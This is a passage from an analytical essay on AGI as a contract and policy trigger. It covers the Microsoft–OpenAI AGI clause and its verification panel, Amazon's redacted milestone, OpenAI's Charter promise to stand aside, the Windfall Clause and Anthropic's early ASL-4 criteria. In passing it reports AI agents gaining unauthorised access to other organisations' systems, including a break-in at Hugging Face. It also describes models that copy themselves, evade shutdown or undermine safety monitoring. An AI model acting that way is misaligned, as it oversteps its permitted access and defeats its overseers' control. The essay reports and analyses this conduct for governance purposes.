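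Even this threshold leaves room for argument. On Anthropic's index, METR measured an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company already had. But they disagreed only about whether the company had just met the threshold or was about to, a much smaller gap than the roughly four years that separate people arguing over AGI.

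### Which uses of a trigger survive

A trigger doesn't need a sudden change in the technology if its purpose is to settle who must do what, and when.

| Purpose of the trigger | Does it depend on a sudden change at AGI? | What remains after the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of runaway self-improvement | Yes | AGI is the wrong signal, and research speed is a better one |
| Choose which models need closer testing | No | A general score still works as a first screen |
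| Change the terms of a contract | No | Any line works if the parties agree on the test in advance |
| Get rivals to act together | No | A shared line can still help if it is hard to dispute |
| Share out the gains from AI | No | Measures of wages or profits fit the purpose better |

The argument affects contracts least, because their parties can choose any threshold they like. A publisher and an author can agree that royalties rise after 10,000 copies without believing that the ten-thousandth copy is special. Microsoft and OpenAI could similarly have tied their deal to a named test. The argument would have given them no reason to prefer AGI to a date, but a date would not have protected either company against unexpectedly fast progress.

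It is harder for rival governments to coordinate a pause at AGI if one of them thinks AI is equally risky just before and just after AGI is reached, because that government may see little reason to pause there. It might still agree to a pause at a fixed point if the alternative were no pause at all, much as countries accept a border that follows no river or mountain range.

A line set by convention can also give people an excuse to wait. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the constant promise of AGI lets governments put off dealing with AI that already affects people's lives. A rule with one distant trigger could have the same effect, especially if officials assumed that no action was needed until AGI was declared. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring regular testing and reporting from the start and reserving the trigger for stronger measures.

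## Who declares that AGI has been reached

Someone must have the authority to decide when a trigger takes effect. Giving anyone that authority is especially hard when the parties stand to gain or lose billions from the decision, as Microsoft and OpenAI did under their AGI clause. The clause lasted from 2019 until April 2026, and OpenAI never declared AGI under it, so its history shows how two companies with good lawyers negotiated over who would verify AGI, but not how that verifier would have ruled.

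### When OpenAI's board decided alone

In July 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. Willison quotes its solution, which was to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Limiting the license to pre-AGI technologies kept the most powerful future systems out of the deal, which made sense for a company controlled by a nonprofit whose stated mission was that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

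The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement uses the definition in OpenAI's Charter almost word for word, so Microsoft had accepted all of that definition's gaps. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) reports that OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare AGI. No published account mentions a requirement that the board produce evidence.

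Accounts differ on what would have followed. Willison writes that Microsoft's commercial rights would have become "null and void". Ticong writes that Microsoft could have kept using the models it already had but risked losing everything OpenAI developed afterwards. Even in that case, Microsoft would have had perhaps only a year or two to find a replacement, because an AI model loses most of its commercial value once rivals sell better ones. It could not have prepared one from OpenAI's research, because the contract also barred it from using that research to build AGI.

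The power to declare AGI could also change hands because, as the essayist enlightenedspectator points out in *Artificial General Intelligence*, it belonged to whichever directors controlled OpenAI at the time. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman without warning Microsoft, then reinstated him within days under pressure from employees and investors. Microsoft had committed $13 billion by then, in rounds that Quartz (2026) lists as $1 billion, $2 billion and $10 billion. After the crisis, it received a non-voting seat on the new board.

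The $100 billion profit threshold reported for 2023 gave Microsoft some protection, because Microsoft had to approve the calculation and because an investor that has already received its maximum return loses little when its rights end. Microsoft was far from that maximum. Its planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), while a Microsoft executive testified in the Musk trial that its total revenue from the relationship was about $9.5 billion.

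OpenAI therefore gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, under both the 2019 contract and the reported 2023 terms.

### The dispute of 2025

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can issue ordinary shares but has a stated public purpose. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) describes nearly a year of negotiations with Microsoft as the main obstacle. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely on the basis of one high-performing model.

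The threat was useful even if OpenAI never meant to carry it out. Microsoft could not predict how a court would interpret "most economically valuable work", so it had reason to make concessions to remove the risk. A precise definition would have weakened the threat, because Microsoft could have checked how close OpenAI was to meeting it.

This may help explain why press reports that year of an unpublished OpenAI paper on levels of AI capability drew interest. If OpenAI had published a scale that placed its models well below AGI, Microsoft could have cited it to dispute an early declaration. If the scale had placed them close to AGI, it would have given Microsoft a clearer warning and strengthened OpenAI's claim. The reports alone cannot establish why OpenAI did not publish the paper.

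Microsoft could already quote OpenAI's own public statements about AGI. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness", and in August Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* notes the irony that the next contract still tied a great deal of money to the term.

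### The panel of October 2025

Under the agreement of 28 October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Nolan calls this a win for Microsoft. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* makes a broader case for the panel, arguing that an announcement with such large effects on financial markets shouldn't rest on one company's use of a buzzword.

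The companies also made fewer of their terms depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Microsoft's exclusivity, its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods and the revenue share still depended on AGI, though the research rights would lapse in 2030 even without it.

The revenue share was still worth a lot. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts it at 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. If OpenAI earned $40 billion in a year, verification of AGI would have saved it $8 billion annually. Microsoft would have lost that $8 billion, but as the owner of about 27 per cent of OpenAI it would have recovered roughly $2.2 billion through its shares, for a net loss of nearly $6 billion. (This example leaves out the money OpenAI received from Microsoft's own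 sales of OpenAI's models.) Payments would have stopped only when the panel verified AGI, so a six-month review would have been worth $4 billion in payments to Microsoft, and both companies had a financial interest in how fast the experts worked.

OpenAI's announcement also words the AGI condition differently for each term. The exclusive rights last "until" AGI, and the revenue share lasts until the panel "verifies" it. A limit on the computing power Microsoft may use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology applies before AGI is "declared". If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had disagreed, Microsoft's computing limit might have ended while OpenAI's payments continued. The full contract may deal with this, but the companies have not published it.

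Microsoft and OpenAI never published who would sit on the panel that verifies an AGI declaration, who would choose its members, how certain they had to be, or whether either company could appeal. TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* raised the questions about membership and method at the time. It also claims that the deal helps cement the definition of AGI, which is hard to accept because the announcement contains no definition.

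In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it has been reached were unchanged, but they described neither. Two possible definitions were public by then, the Charter's wording and the reported profit threshold, and each would need a different kind of expert to apply it. An accountant can assess whether a business is able to earn $100 billion. Judging whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work would take labour economists and people who test AI models, and they would probably disagree about what to measure.

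On the published terms, the panel also could act only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. It could reject a false declaration, but neither Microsoft nor anyone else could ask it to examine a system that OpenAI had chosen not to mention. This suited the contract, in which OpenAI had a reason to declare early, but it would not suit a safety rule, which would give the developer a reason to say nothing.

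### How ordinary contracts use experts

Businesses often hire an outside expert to settle a technical question. If the buyer and seller of a company disagree about its final accounts, their contract may send the disputed items to an independent accountant. Many commercial leases let a surveyor set the new rent when the landlord and tenant can't agree on it. These clauses, known as expert determination, usually specify:

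- who appoints the expert if the parties cannot agree on one, which is often a professional body
- the exact question the expert must answer
- what each side may submit, and by when
- who pays
- whether the finding is final, which it usually is except in cases of fraud or obvious error

The AGI panel may have had all of this in the unpublished contract. But it would have had no comparable cases, because nobody has verified AGI before. A surveyor, by contrast, can look at the rents of similar buildings nearby, and an accountant can follow accounting standards.

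An AGI panel answers yes or no, so a small difference in judgment could shift the whole revenue share. A surveyor's small error makes a rent only slightly too high, which both sides can usually accept. Drafters could soften the effect of a panel's finding by making the consequences gradual. For example, the share could fall from 20 to 15 per cent when the panel finds that AI matches professionals in a quarter of listed occupations, and to 10 per cent when it reaches half. Less money would then depend on each finding, so the parties would have less reason to dispute it.

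Experts are also better at finding facts than at interpreting contracts. They can judge how well a model does an accountant's job, but whether "most economically valuable work" includes plumbing depends on what the parties agreed, and a company that disliked the panel's answer could have taken it to court. An expert panel therefore still needs a clear definition to apply.

### Why the companies dropped the clause

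OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the October terms on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. It gives simplicity, flexibility and certainty as the reasons for the new deal, and says that greater predictability will help both companies build AI at scale.

| Term | When it ended under the October 2025 deal | What the April 2026 deal changed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive licence | At AGI | Became non-exclusive immediately |
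| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI | Run through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if sooner | No published change |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI | Still runs through 2032 |

Even the claim that the clause has ended is partly an inference. Willison reads the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" as ending it, "as far as I can tell", and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft, says outright that the clause is gone. The table supports this for payments and exclusivity, but the companies have not explained what happened to the research rights. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para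 AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) concludes that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI no longer has any formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

In the best-sourced account, the clause was removed as part of a settlement about cloud computing that had little to do with AGI. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the talks began because OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Altman and Satya Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves. Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft.

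Exame infers that OpenAI also wanted more corporate customers and was preparing to list its shares, and that Microsoft no longer had to worry that a symbolic declaration would undo billions of dollars of investment. Neither company has confirmed these motives, but both seem plausible. Investors in a public company would want to know when its payments to Microsoft end, and a fixed date of 2030 is much more useful to them than one that depends on a panel OpenAI hasn't described agreeing that it has built AGI.

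In September, Greg Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. If the October terms had still applied then, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider whether his remark counted as a declaration. A contract can prevent that confusion by requiring a formal notice signed by a named officer or the board.

### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due at the end of March and $35 billion later. During the negotiations, The Information reported that the $35 billion would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock-market listing. Reuters could not verify that report, according to its story in The Standard, *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*.

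The signed documents confirm only half of it. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing for investors, says Amazon must buy its remaining shares when OpenAI meets "specified milestones" or lists in the United States, whichever comes first. The contract itself, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), calls the milestone a "Mandatory Funding Event" and redacts the definition. Amazon says it redacted the information because it is "not material" and is of a kind the company treats as confidential. Outsiders cannot tell what milestones would have obliged Amazon to pay $35 billion within five business days.

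GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works, and what they're keeping secret* takes a comment by Altman as a sign that AGI was not the milestone. He told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But the remark is about deals that stop at AGI, as the Microsoft deal would have, so it doesn't rule out AGI as the milestone that would have started Amazon's payment. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) still described the money as contingent on a listing or a technological milestone.

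Amazon had paid its full $50 billion investment in OpenAI by the end of July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after that, and that Amazon's filing does not identify any milestone that released the money.

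Under the contract, meeting the milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, but Amazon could also choose to buy some of them at any time. The $13.7 billion payment covered only some of the shares, so it was probably voluntary, although the redactions and an exception for legal limits on share purchases make this uncertain. The second payment could have been voluntary or compulsory. A listing is unlikely to have forced it, because that deadline runs from a public registration statement and OpenAI's filing in June was confidential. Nothing published shows that AGI played any part.

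The unredacted parts of the contract are more careful about procedure than the published terms of the Microsoft deal. OpenAI must notify Amazon in writing within two business days of reaching the milestone, and a late notice only delays Amazon's obligation. The Delaware courts hear disputes without a jury. The commitment expires at the end of 2028, so neither side has to wait indefinitely for a milestone that may never be reached. But if the redacted milestone was AGI, OpenAI had a $35 billion incentive to declare it early, and Amazon's only protection was a lawsuit unless the redacted passages provide for a verifier.

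No later investment deal with an AGI condition appears to be public, and Altman's remark suggests that OpenAI doesn't want another clause like Microsoft's.

### Choices for the next drafter

The most important choice is who can start the process. If the developer gains from a declaration, as OpenAI did, an outside panel only needs the power to check the developer's claims. If a declaration would cost the developer money, the other party to the agreement or a regulator needs the power to demand a review, and the panel should be able to open one itself.

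In arbitration, each side commonly names one panel member, and those two choose a chair. The chair decides whenever the other two disagree, which they often will. A professional body could appoint the panel instead, but judging AGI is not an established profession, and many of the people who know most about it work for AI companies or own shares in them. Without an agreed definition of AGI, the choice of members nearly determines the result. A panel that shared Tyler Cowen's view of o3 would have verified AGI in April 2025, while one that shared Gary Marcus's view would not have verified it in September 2026. Drafters should appoint members when they sign the contract, before anyone knows which model the panel will judge, and require them to state publicly what evidence would convince them.

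The panel also needs access to more than released products, because a laboratory's most capable model may be one it uses only internally. Ordinary expert determination often requires sharing the evidence with both sides, but OpenAI would not want to show its unreleased models to Microsoft. Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI on its own since October 2025, and it also sells Anthropic's Claude in its office software. The panel could see everything and give Microsoft a summary, but Microsoft would then have to accept a multibillion-dollar finding without being able to check it. Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings raised much the same problem.

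The voting rule can change the result even with the same experts and evidence. If each member of a three-person panel votes independently, recognises a system that has reached the milestone 70 per cent of the time, and wrongly accepts one that hasn't 20 per cent of the time, a majority vote would recognise a qualifying system about 78 per cent of the time and wrongly accept a non-qualifying one about 10 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity would reduce those rates to about 34 per cent and 1 per cent.

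| Votes needed | Chance of verifying a system that qualifies | Chance of verifying one that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 97% | 49% |
| Two of three | 78% | 10% |
| All three | 34% | 1% |

Majority voting is a reasonable rule for a contract between two companies, where an error in either direction costs somebody money. For a safety rule, a single vote might be enough to impose temporary safeguards while the panel gathers more evidence, because missing AGI could be much worse than a false alarm. Requiring unanimity would favour whichever side did not want AGI declared. Members of a real panel would also be less independent than this example assumes, because those who share a definition of AGI will tend to make the same mistakes.

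Finally, the rule needs a deadline for the panel's decision and a default outcome if the panel misses it or cannot agree. A commercial contract can keep the existing terms in place by default and backdate any later finding to the day of the declaration, so that neither side profits from delay. Backdating works for payments because one company can refund another, but safeguards cannot be applied retroactively, so a safety rule should require them from the day the review begins.

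## Company promises that AGI or a windfall would set off

The AGI clause was part of a contract with Microsoft, whose lawyers could hold OpenAI to it. AI companies have also made promises to the public that depend on AGI or on enormous profits, but the public has no such contract. In 2018 OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that came close to building AGI first. Soon afterwards a group of researchers proposed the Windfall Clause, a similar promise that enormous profits would trigger.

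### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. Case-by-case agreements would settle the details, but the typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

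Suppose the leading laboratory wants six months to test its system, and OpenAI is two months behind. If the leader takes all six months, OpenAI overtakes it, so the leader is tempted to test for less than two months. If OpenAI stops competing, the leader can finish its tests, perhaps with the help of OpenAI's safety researchers and computing power. But the leader will slow down only if it trusts OpenAI to keep the promise and no third laboratory is close behind. Because there are several strong developers in 2026, one company's withdrawal would give the leader much less time than it might have in 2018.

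The promise suited OpenAI's status as a nonprofit at the time. Under the Charter, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Greg Brockman making the same point: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

### Whether the Charter still stands

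OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, but by then it was describing itself through a different set of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them contains a promise to stand aside, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer do that. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the same five principles guide its work.

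Euronews probably exaggerated, since Altman did not withdraw the Charter and promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. The Charter also has some legal support that it lacked in 2018. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to agree to its 2025 restructuring. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), the resulting agreements require the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. In September the campaign asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual mission report, then still due, that it remains committed to standing aside, and to describe how it is preparing to do so.

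The closest substitute in Altman's principles is his expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This expectation has no trigger and would let OpenAI keep competing. OpenAI's leaders have since moved further from the Charter's reasoning. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman argue that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

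There is a good argument for that change of mind. Standing aside would leave one project with the most powerful technology in the world, and Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that Altman now ranks such concentration alongside losing control of AI as a danger to avoid. (In the same remarks he said that "pacing" development, as he and his rivals had just pledged to do, does not mean stopping.) But someone who thinks standing aside is dangerous should say that the 2018 promise was a mistake and withdraw it. If OpenAI leaves the promise in force while arguing against its premise, rivals can't tell what it would do.

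### Whether the condition has been met

The Charter does not name a judge, so OpenAI itself would decide how close a rival was to AGI, whether the rival was "value-aligned", and how likely it was to succeed.

Hassabis's forecast of AGI in 2028 or 2029 is close to meeting the condition. Suppose he is sure of the forecast and thinks every month in those years equally likely. On 1 December 2026, the chance of AGI within two years would be 11 in 24, or 46 per cent, and the condition would not be met. By 1 February 2027, it would be 13 in 24, or 54 per cent, and the condition would be met, though only the date would have changed. Allowing a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives after 2029 would delay this by only a month.

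However, Hassabis was forecasting when AGI would arrive, not who would build it, and he may define AGI differently from the Charter. The promise concerns a particular project that is close to building AGI before OpenAI does. If there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and four laboratories are equally likely to be first, each has only a 20 per cent chance. A close race between many laboratories, which the Charter's drafters feared, could therefore keep the condition from ever being met.

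Brockman believes OpenAI has already reached AGI. If he is right, no other project can reach it first, and the promise has lapsed. As in the Microsoft deal, declaring AGI early would free OpenAI from an obligation.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the rival. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of development has roughly doubled, and the company presents itself as founded on safety. Someone who thought the promise already applied could also argue that two years is a long time at that pace, and that the drafters based the condition on a probability rather than a certainty so that OpenAI would act early. Not For Private Gain asks how OpenAI would carry out the promise, but does not argue that the condition has been met.

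OpenAI could reply that Anthropic is not ahead, since the two companies' best models have repeatedly overtaken each other. It could question whether Anthropic is safety-conscious enough, because Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, as Not For Private Gain notes. That reply would be awkward because OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, but the Charter does not require OpenAI to be the safer of the two. OpenAI could also point out that the Charter's phrase "a typical triggering condition might be" introduces an example. And an agreement between two of the largest AI companies to stop competing could break antitrust law. Altman has said that laboratories need no antitrust exemption to start reassuring the public about safety, but sharing safety methods is a much smaller step than leaving the market.

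OpenAI could probably use these replies to avoid standing aside under almost any circumstances. The rule is unlikely to take effect, because three of its terms are undefined and the company that would have to stand aside is the one applying it.

### The Windfall Clause

A promise about money can be much more exact. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a contract to donate a rising share of their profits if those profits become a windfall. It suggests a rough threshold of annual profits equal to 1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The researchers found no company in history that had earned so much. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06 per cent of gross world product.

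The payments work like income tax, with a higher rate on each higher bracket of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer their brackets only as an illustration. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the slice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
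| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away a little under 10 per cent of its pre-tax profit. If the world economy produces $120 trillion a year, roughly its present size, payments start at an annual profit of $120 billion and the 20 per cent rate starts at $1.2 trillion. Anthropic would owe nothing even if its whole run rate of $68 billion were profit. A company would also owe nothing if it earned, in a single year, all of the $100 billion that reportedly counted as AGI in Microsoft and OpenAI's 2023 agreement.

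O'Keefe and colleagues put the 1 per cent slice below the windfall so that companies would start with small payments. A company that had already made some would find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound, and the organisation distributing the money would have time to learn its job. They also wanted the total owed to rise smoothly, because a large payment falling due at a single point would give a company a strong motive to stay just below it.

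### Why it is easier to verify than AGI

Checking a windfall trigger takes two numbers, the company's profit and the size of the world economy. The profit comes from the company's financial statements, and the contract can name a body such as the World Bank to supply the other figure. Nobody has to define intelligence, and a modest error has little effect on the payment. If the two sides disagree by $10 billion about the profit of a company in the 20 per cent bracket, only $2 billion of the payment is in dispute.

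A promise tied to profit also has to define profit. O'Keefe and colleagues use income before income taxes, which accounting charges like the one behind most of Anthropic's net loss would probably reduce. A company could also move profit into a subsidiary, so they suggest using consolidated accounts and adding a term that extends the promise to affiliated companies.

A genuine break-up would be harder to deal with. In a $120 trillion world economy, a company that earned $2.4 trillion, or 2 per cent of output, would owe about $251 billion. If it split into two independent companies earning $1.2 trillion each, they would owe $10.8 billion apiece, cutting the total by more than nine-tenths. The same happens, even if nobody is trying to avoid paying, when the windfall goes to a dozen competing developers or to the firms that use AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies might find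 ways around the promise and that careful drafting can solve only part of the problem.

The bigger limitation is that the clause doesn't prevent harm. Like any trigger based on profit, it takes effect late. It also sets no conditions on how the company earns the money, so a developer could skip every safety test and still keep the promise.

A windfall clause might reduce danger indirectly. In an earlier, shorter paper, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) hoped that sharing the gains across borders would ease international competition, since a country has less reason to cut corners if it benefits no matter who wins. With these brackets, though, the winner in the $5 trillion example keeps more than 90 per cent of its profit, and a share of the rest would not reassure a country that fears a rival's weapons.

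In the 2019 paper, O'Keefe and his co-authors also respond to the objection that governments should simply tax windfalls. They argue that companies can adopt the clause individually, without the political majority a tax requires, and that tax revenue mostly stays in the country that collects it. They accept that taxation might be better overall, and the clause could excuse a company if the combined burden of taxes and the clause became too high.

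### From a cap on profits to a share of the company

OpenAI had already tried something similar in 2019, when it created a for-profit subsidiary and capped what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues list this as a variant of their clause, with the advantage that it directly limits individual shareholders' fortunes.

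The cap lasted about six years. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* explains that investors who provided $6.6 billion in late 2024 could treat the money as debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with no limit on profits. OpenAI made that change in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares. Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026.

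Whether the public gained from the exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the investors' caps had totaled $1 trillion and that the Foundation's one-quarter stake never shrinks as OpenAI issues new shares.

| Total profit paid out over time | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with a quarter of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $125 billion |
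| $1 trillion | $0 | $250 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $500 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

The cap and the shares are worth the same to the nonprofit at about $1.33 trillion. Below that, the Foundation does better with shares, which have been valuable from the first day and which it can use to address problems that AI causes now. Above that, the nonprofit would have done much better under the cap. OpenAI adopted the cap in case AGI made it enormously profitable, and in that case the public has lost most of what it was due. However, profits might never have reached the cap if investors had refused to keep funding the research.

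One part of the new arrangement still resembles a windfall trigger. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that the Foundation would receive significant additional shares if the company's share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. The value of Microsoft's stake implied a company value of about $500 billion at the time, so the condition would require roughly $5 trillion before counting newly issued shares. O'Keefe and colleagues had considered a trigger based on market value especially promising because a company cannot easily lower its own value without angering its shareholders. However, the Foundation's extra shares would come at the other shareholders' expense, which gives them a reason to ask for a change during the long wait.

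Later writers have treated the Windfall Clause mainly as one option among several. *Democratising AI* (2023) places it between taxation and company discretion, and asks how to compensate the people whose writing and art trained the models, since the models keep generating revenue after training. Altman's principles leave the question mostly to governments, which he says may need to consider "new economic models" so that everyone can share in the gains.

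### Who could hold a company to its word

A promise binds a company only if someone has both the right and a reason to enforce it, and these promises vary widely in whether anyone does.

| Promise | Who could enforce it | What it would take to change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five principles | Nobody | A new post on its website |
| OpenAI's promise to stand aside | Possibly the two attorneys general, through the restructuring agreements | A board decision, and perhaps the attorneys general's consent |
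| OpenAI's profit cap (ended 2025) | The nonprofit's board and the attorneys general | A restructuring that both attorneys general allowed |
| A signed Windfall Clause | The organisation due to receive the money | That organisation's consent |

The Windfall Clause is the strongest of these promises because it is an ordinary contract with an identifiable creditor. Its weak point is that directors owe duties to shareholders, which might prevent them from signing it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors may sign it under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there let directors make reasonable gifts, and O'Keefe and colleagues think a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, not by the enormous sum that might eventually fall due. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005,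 when investors had valued the company at $100 million. He later made over $5.3 billion from them, but that did not make the original grant excessive.

To estimate the cost, they assume that a company in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then pay $488 billion a year forever. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the promise costs $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015.

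This argument gets weaker as the windfall gets nearer. Under the same formula, a company that signed in 2026 and gave itself a 10 per cent chance of reaching that profit by 2040 would be promising about $112 billion. A shareholder could plausibly call that unreasonable, and the company would have far more reason to refuse to sign. The best time to sign was therefore when AGI seemed remote and the promise seemed to cost almost nothing.

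Promises to the public at large have a different problem, which is that few people can enforce them in court. OpenAI's Charter declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, but in American law, enforcing a charity's purposes is mainly the job of a state's attorney general, and other people often struggle to show that they have a right to sue. According to Fortune (2024), Elon Musk sued in 2024 as a past donor to the nonprofit, alleging breach of contract and of fiduciary duty, and asked the court to stop OpenAI from benefiting Microsoft and Altman personally. Few people who care about the Charter have donated enough to try that. A rival laboratory that expected OpenAI's help would also have a weak claim, because the Charter leaves the terms to agreements that nobody has yet negotiated.

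The restructuring agreements may give the Charter's promise some force. When OpenAI's directors make safety and security decisions, they may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. If standing aside for a rival counts as such a decision, the directors would have to ignore the company's $852 billion valuation. If it counts as a business decision, they could consider the shareholders' losses and would almost certainly keep competing. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security".

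Much also depends on the people who apply the rules. Fortune (2026) describes a paper whose author argues that OpenAI's directors are not "really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". The Foundation appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto safety-related decisions, but in September 2026 all but one of the Foundation's board members also sat on the company's board. The agreements required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and OpenAI had not yet named one. However, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in Musk's case that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. Delaying a product for a few weeks is a much smaller step than giving up the business, but it shows that the committee has real power.

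Companies can also keep a promise's wording while changing its context. Mint reports that OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. Adopting the Charter does not clearly stop OpenAI from revising it, and to object, an attorney general would have to judge whether a revision betrayed the mission or adapted it.

Some companies keep such promises without being forced to. Google said before its 2004 stock-market listing that it would put about 1 per cent of its equity and profits towards its foundation, and it did so the next year. But that cost was small and known in advance. A promise to abandon the race would need stronger support, such as a signed contract between rival laboratories with an agreed test and an outside judge. In September, Altman hinted at a safety pact between AI companies (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI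 companies*). If the companies negotiate one, they could include a mutual version of the Charter's promise, which each company would have the right and a strong commercial reason to enforce.

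## Anthropic's general safety levels and what replaced them

Without a pact between companies, a company can bind only itself, which Anthropic has tried to do since September 2023 through its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had published nine versions of the policy by July 2026. The policy began with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The upper levels came closest to a general milestone, but Anthropic never finished writing them.

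### Any one of three dangers

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) thought it too early to define ASL-4 with any confidence. Its early guess was that ASL-4 would involve at least one of these developments:

- AI has become the main source of national security risk in a major area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and no longer just contributes to it.
- A model can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, although a focused human effort could still stop it.
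- A model's weights would be a massive help to a malicious group developing its own dangerous AI.

ASL-4 was defined by a list of criteria joined by "or", although its single number and single set of safeguards made it look like a general milestone. Anthropic described an ASL-4 system as better than the best people in some key areas, but not in all. This kind of rule suits systems with uneven abilities better than an average score does, because one outstanding ability could have been enough to meet it. Like any list, it covered only the dangers its drafters had thought of.

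Anthropic's sketch would have required the same safeguards whichever item on the list a model met. Security would have had to make stealing the weights prohibitively costly, even for a state with help from employees and from the model itself. The sketch also included external audits and automated monitoring of all use, inside and outside the company, with alarms that would set off a shutdown. Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures, and it would have had to make the same case for a model that could design pathogens but showed no independence as for one that could copy itself.

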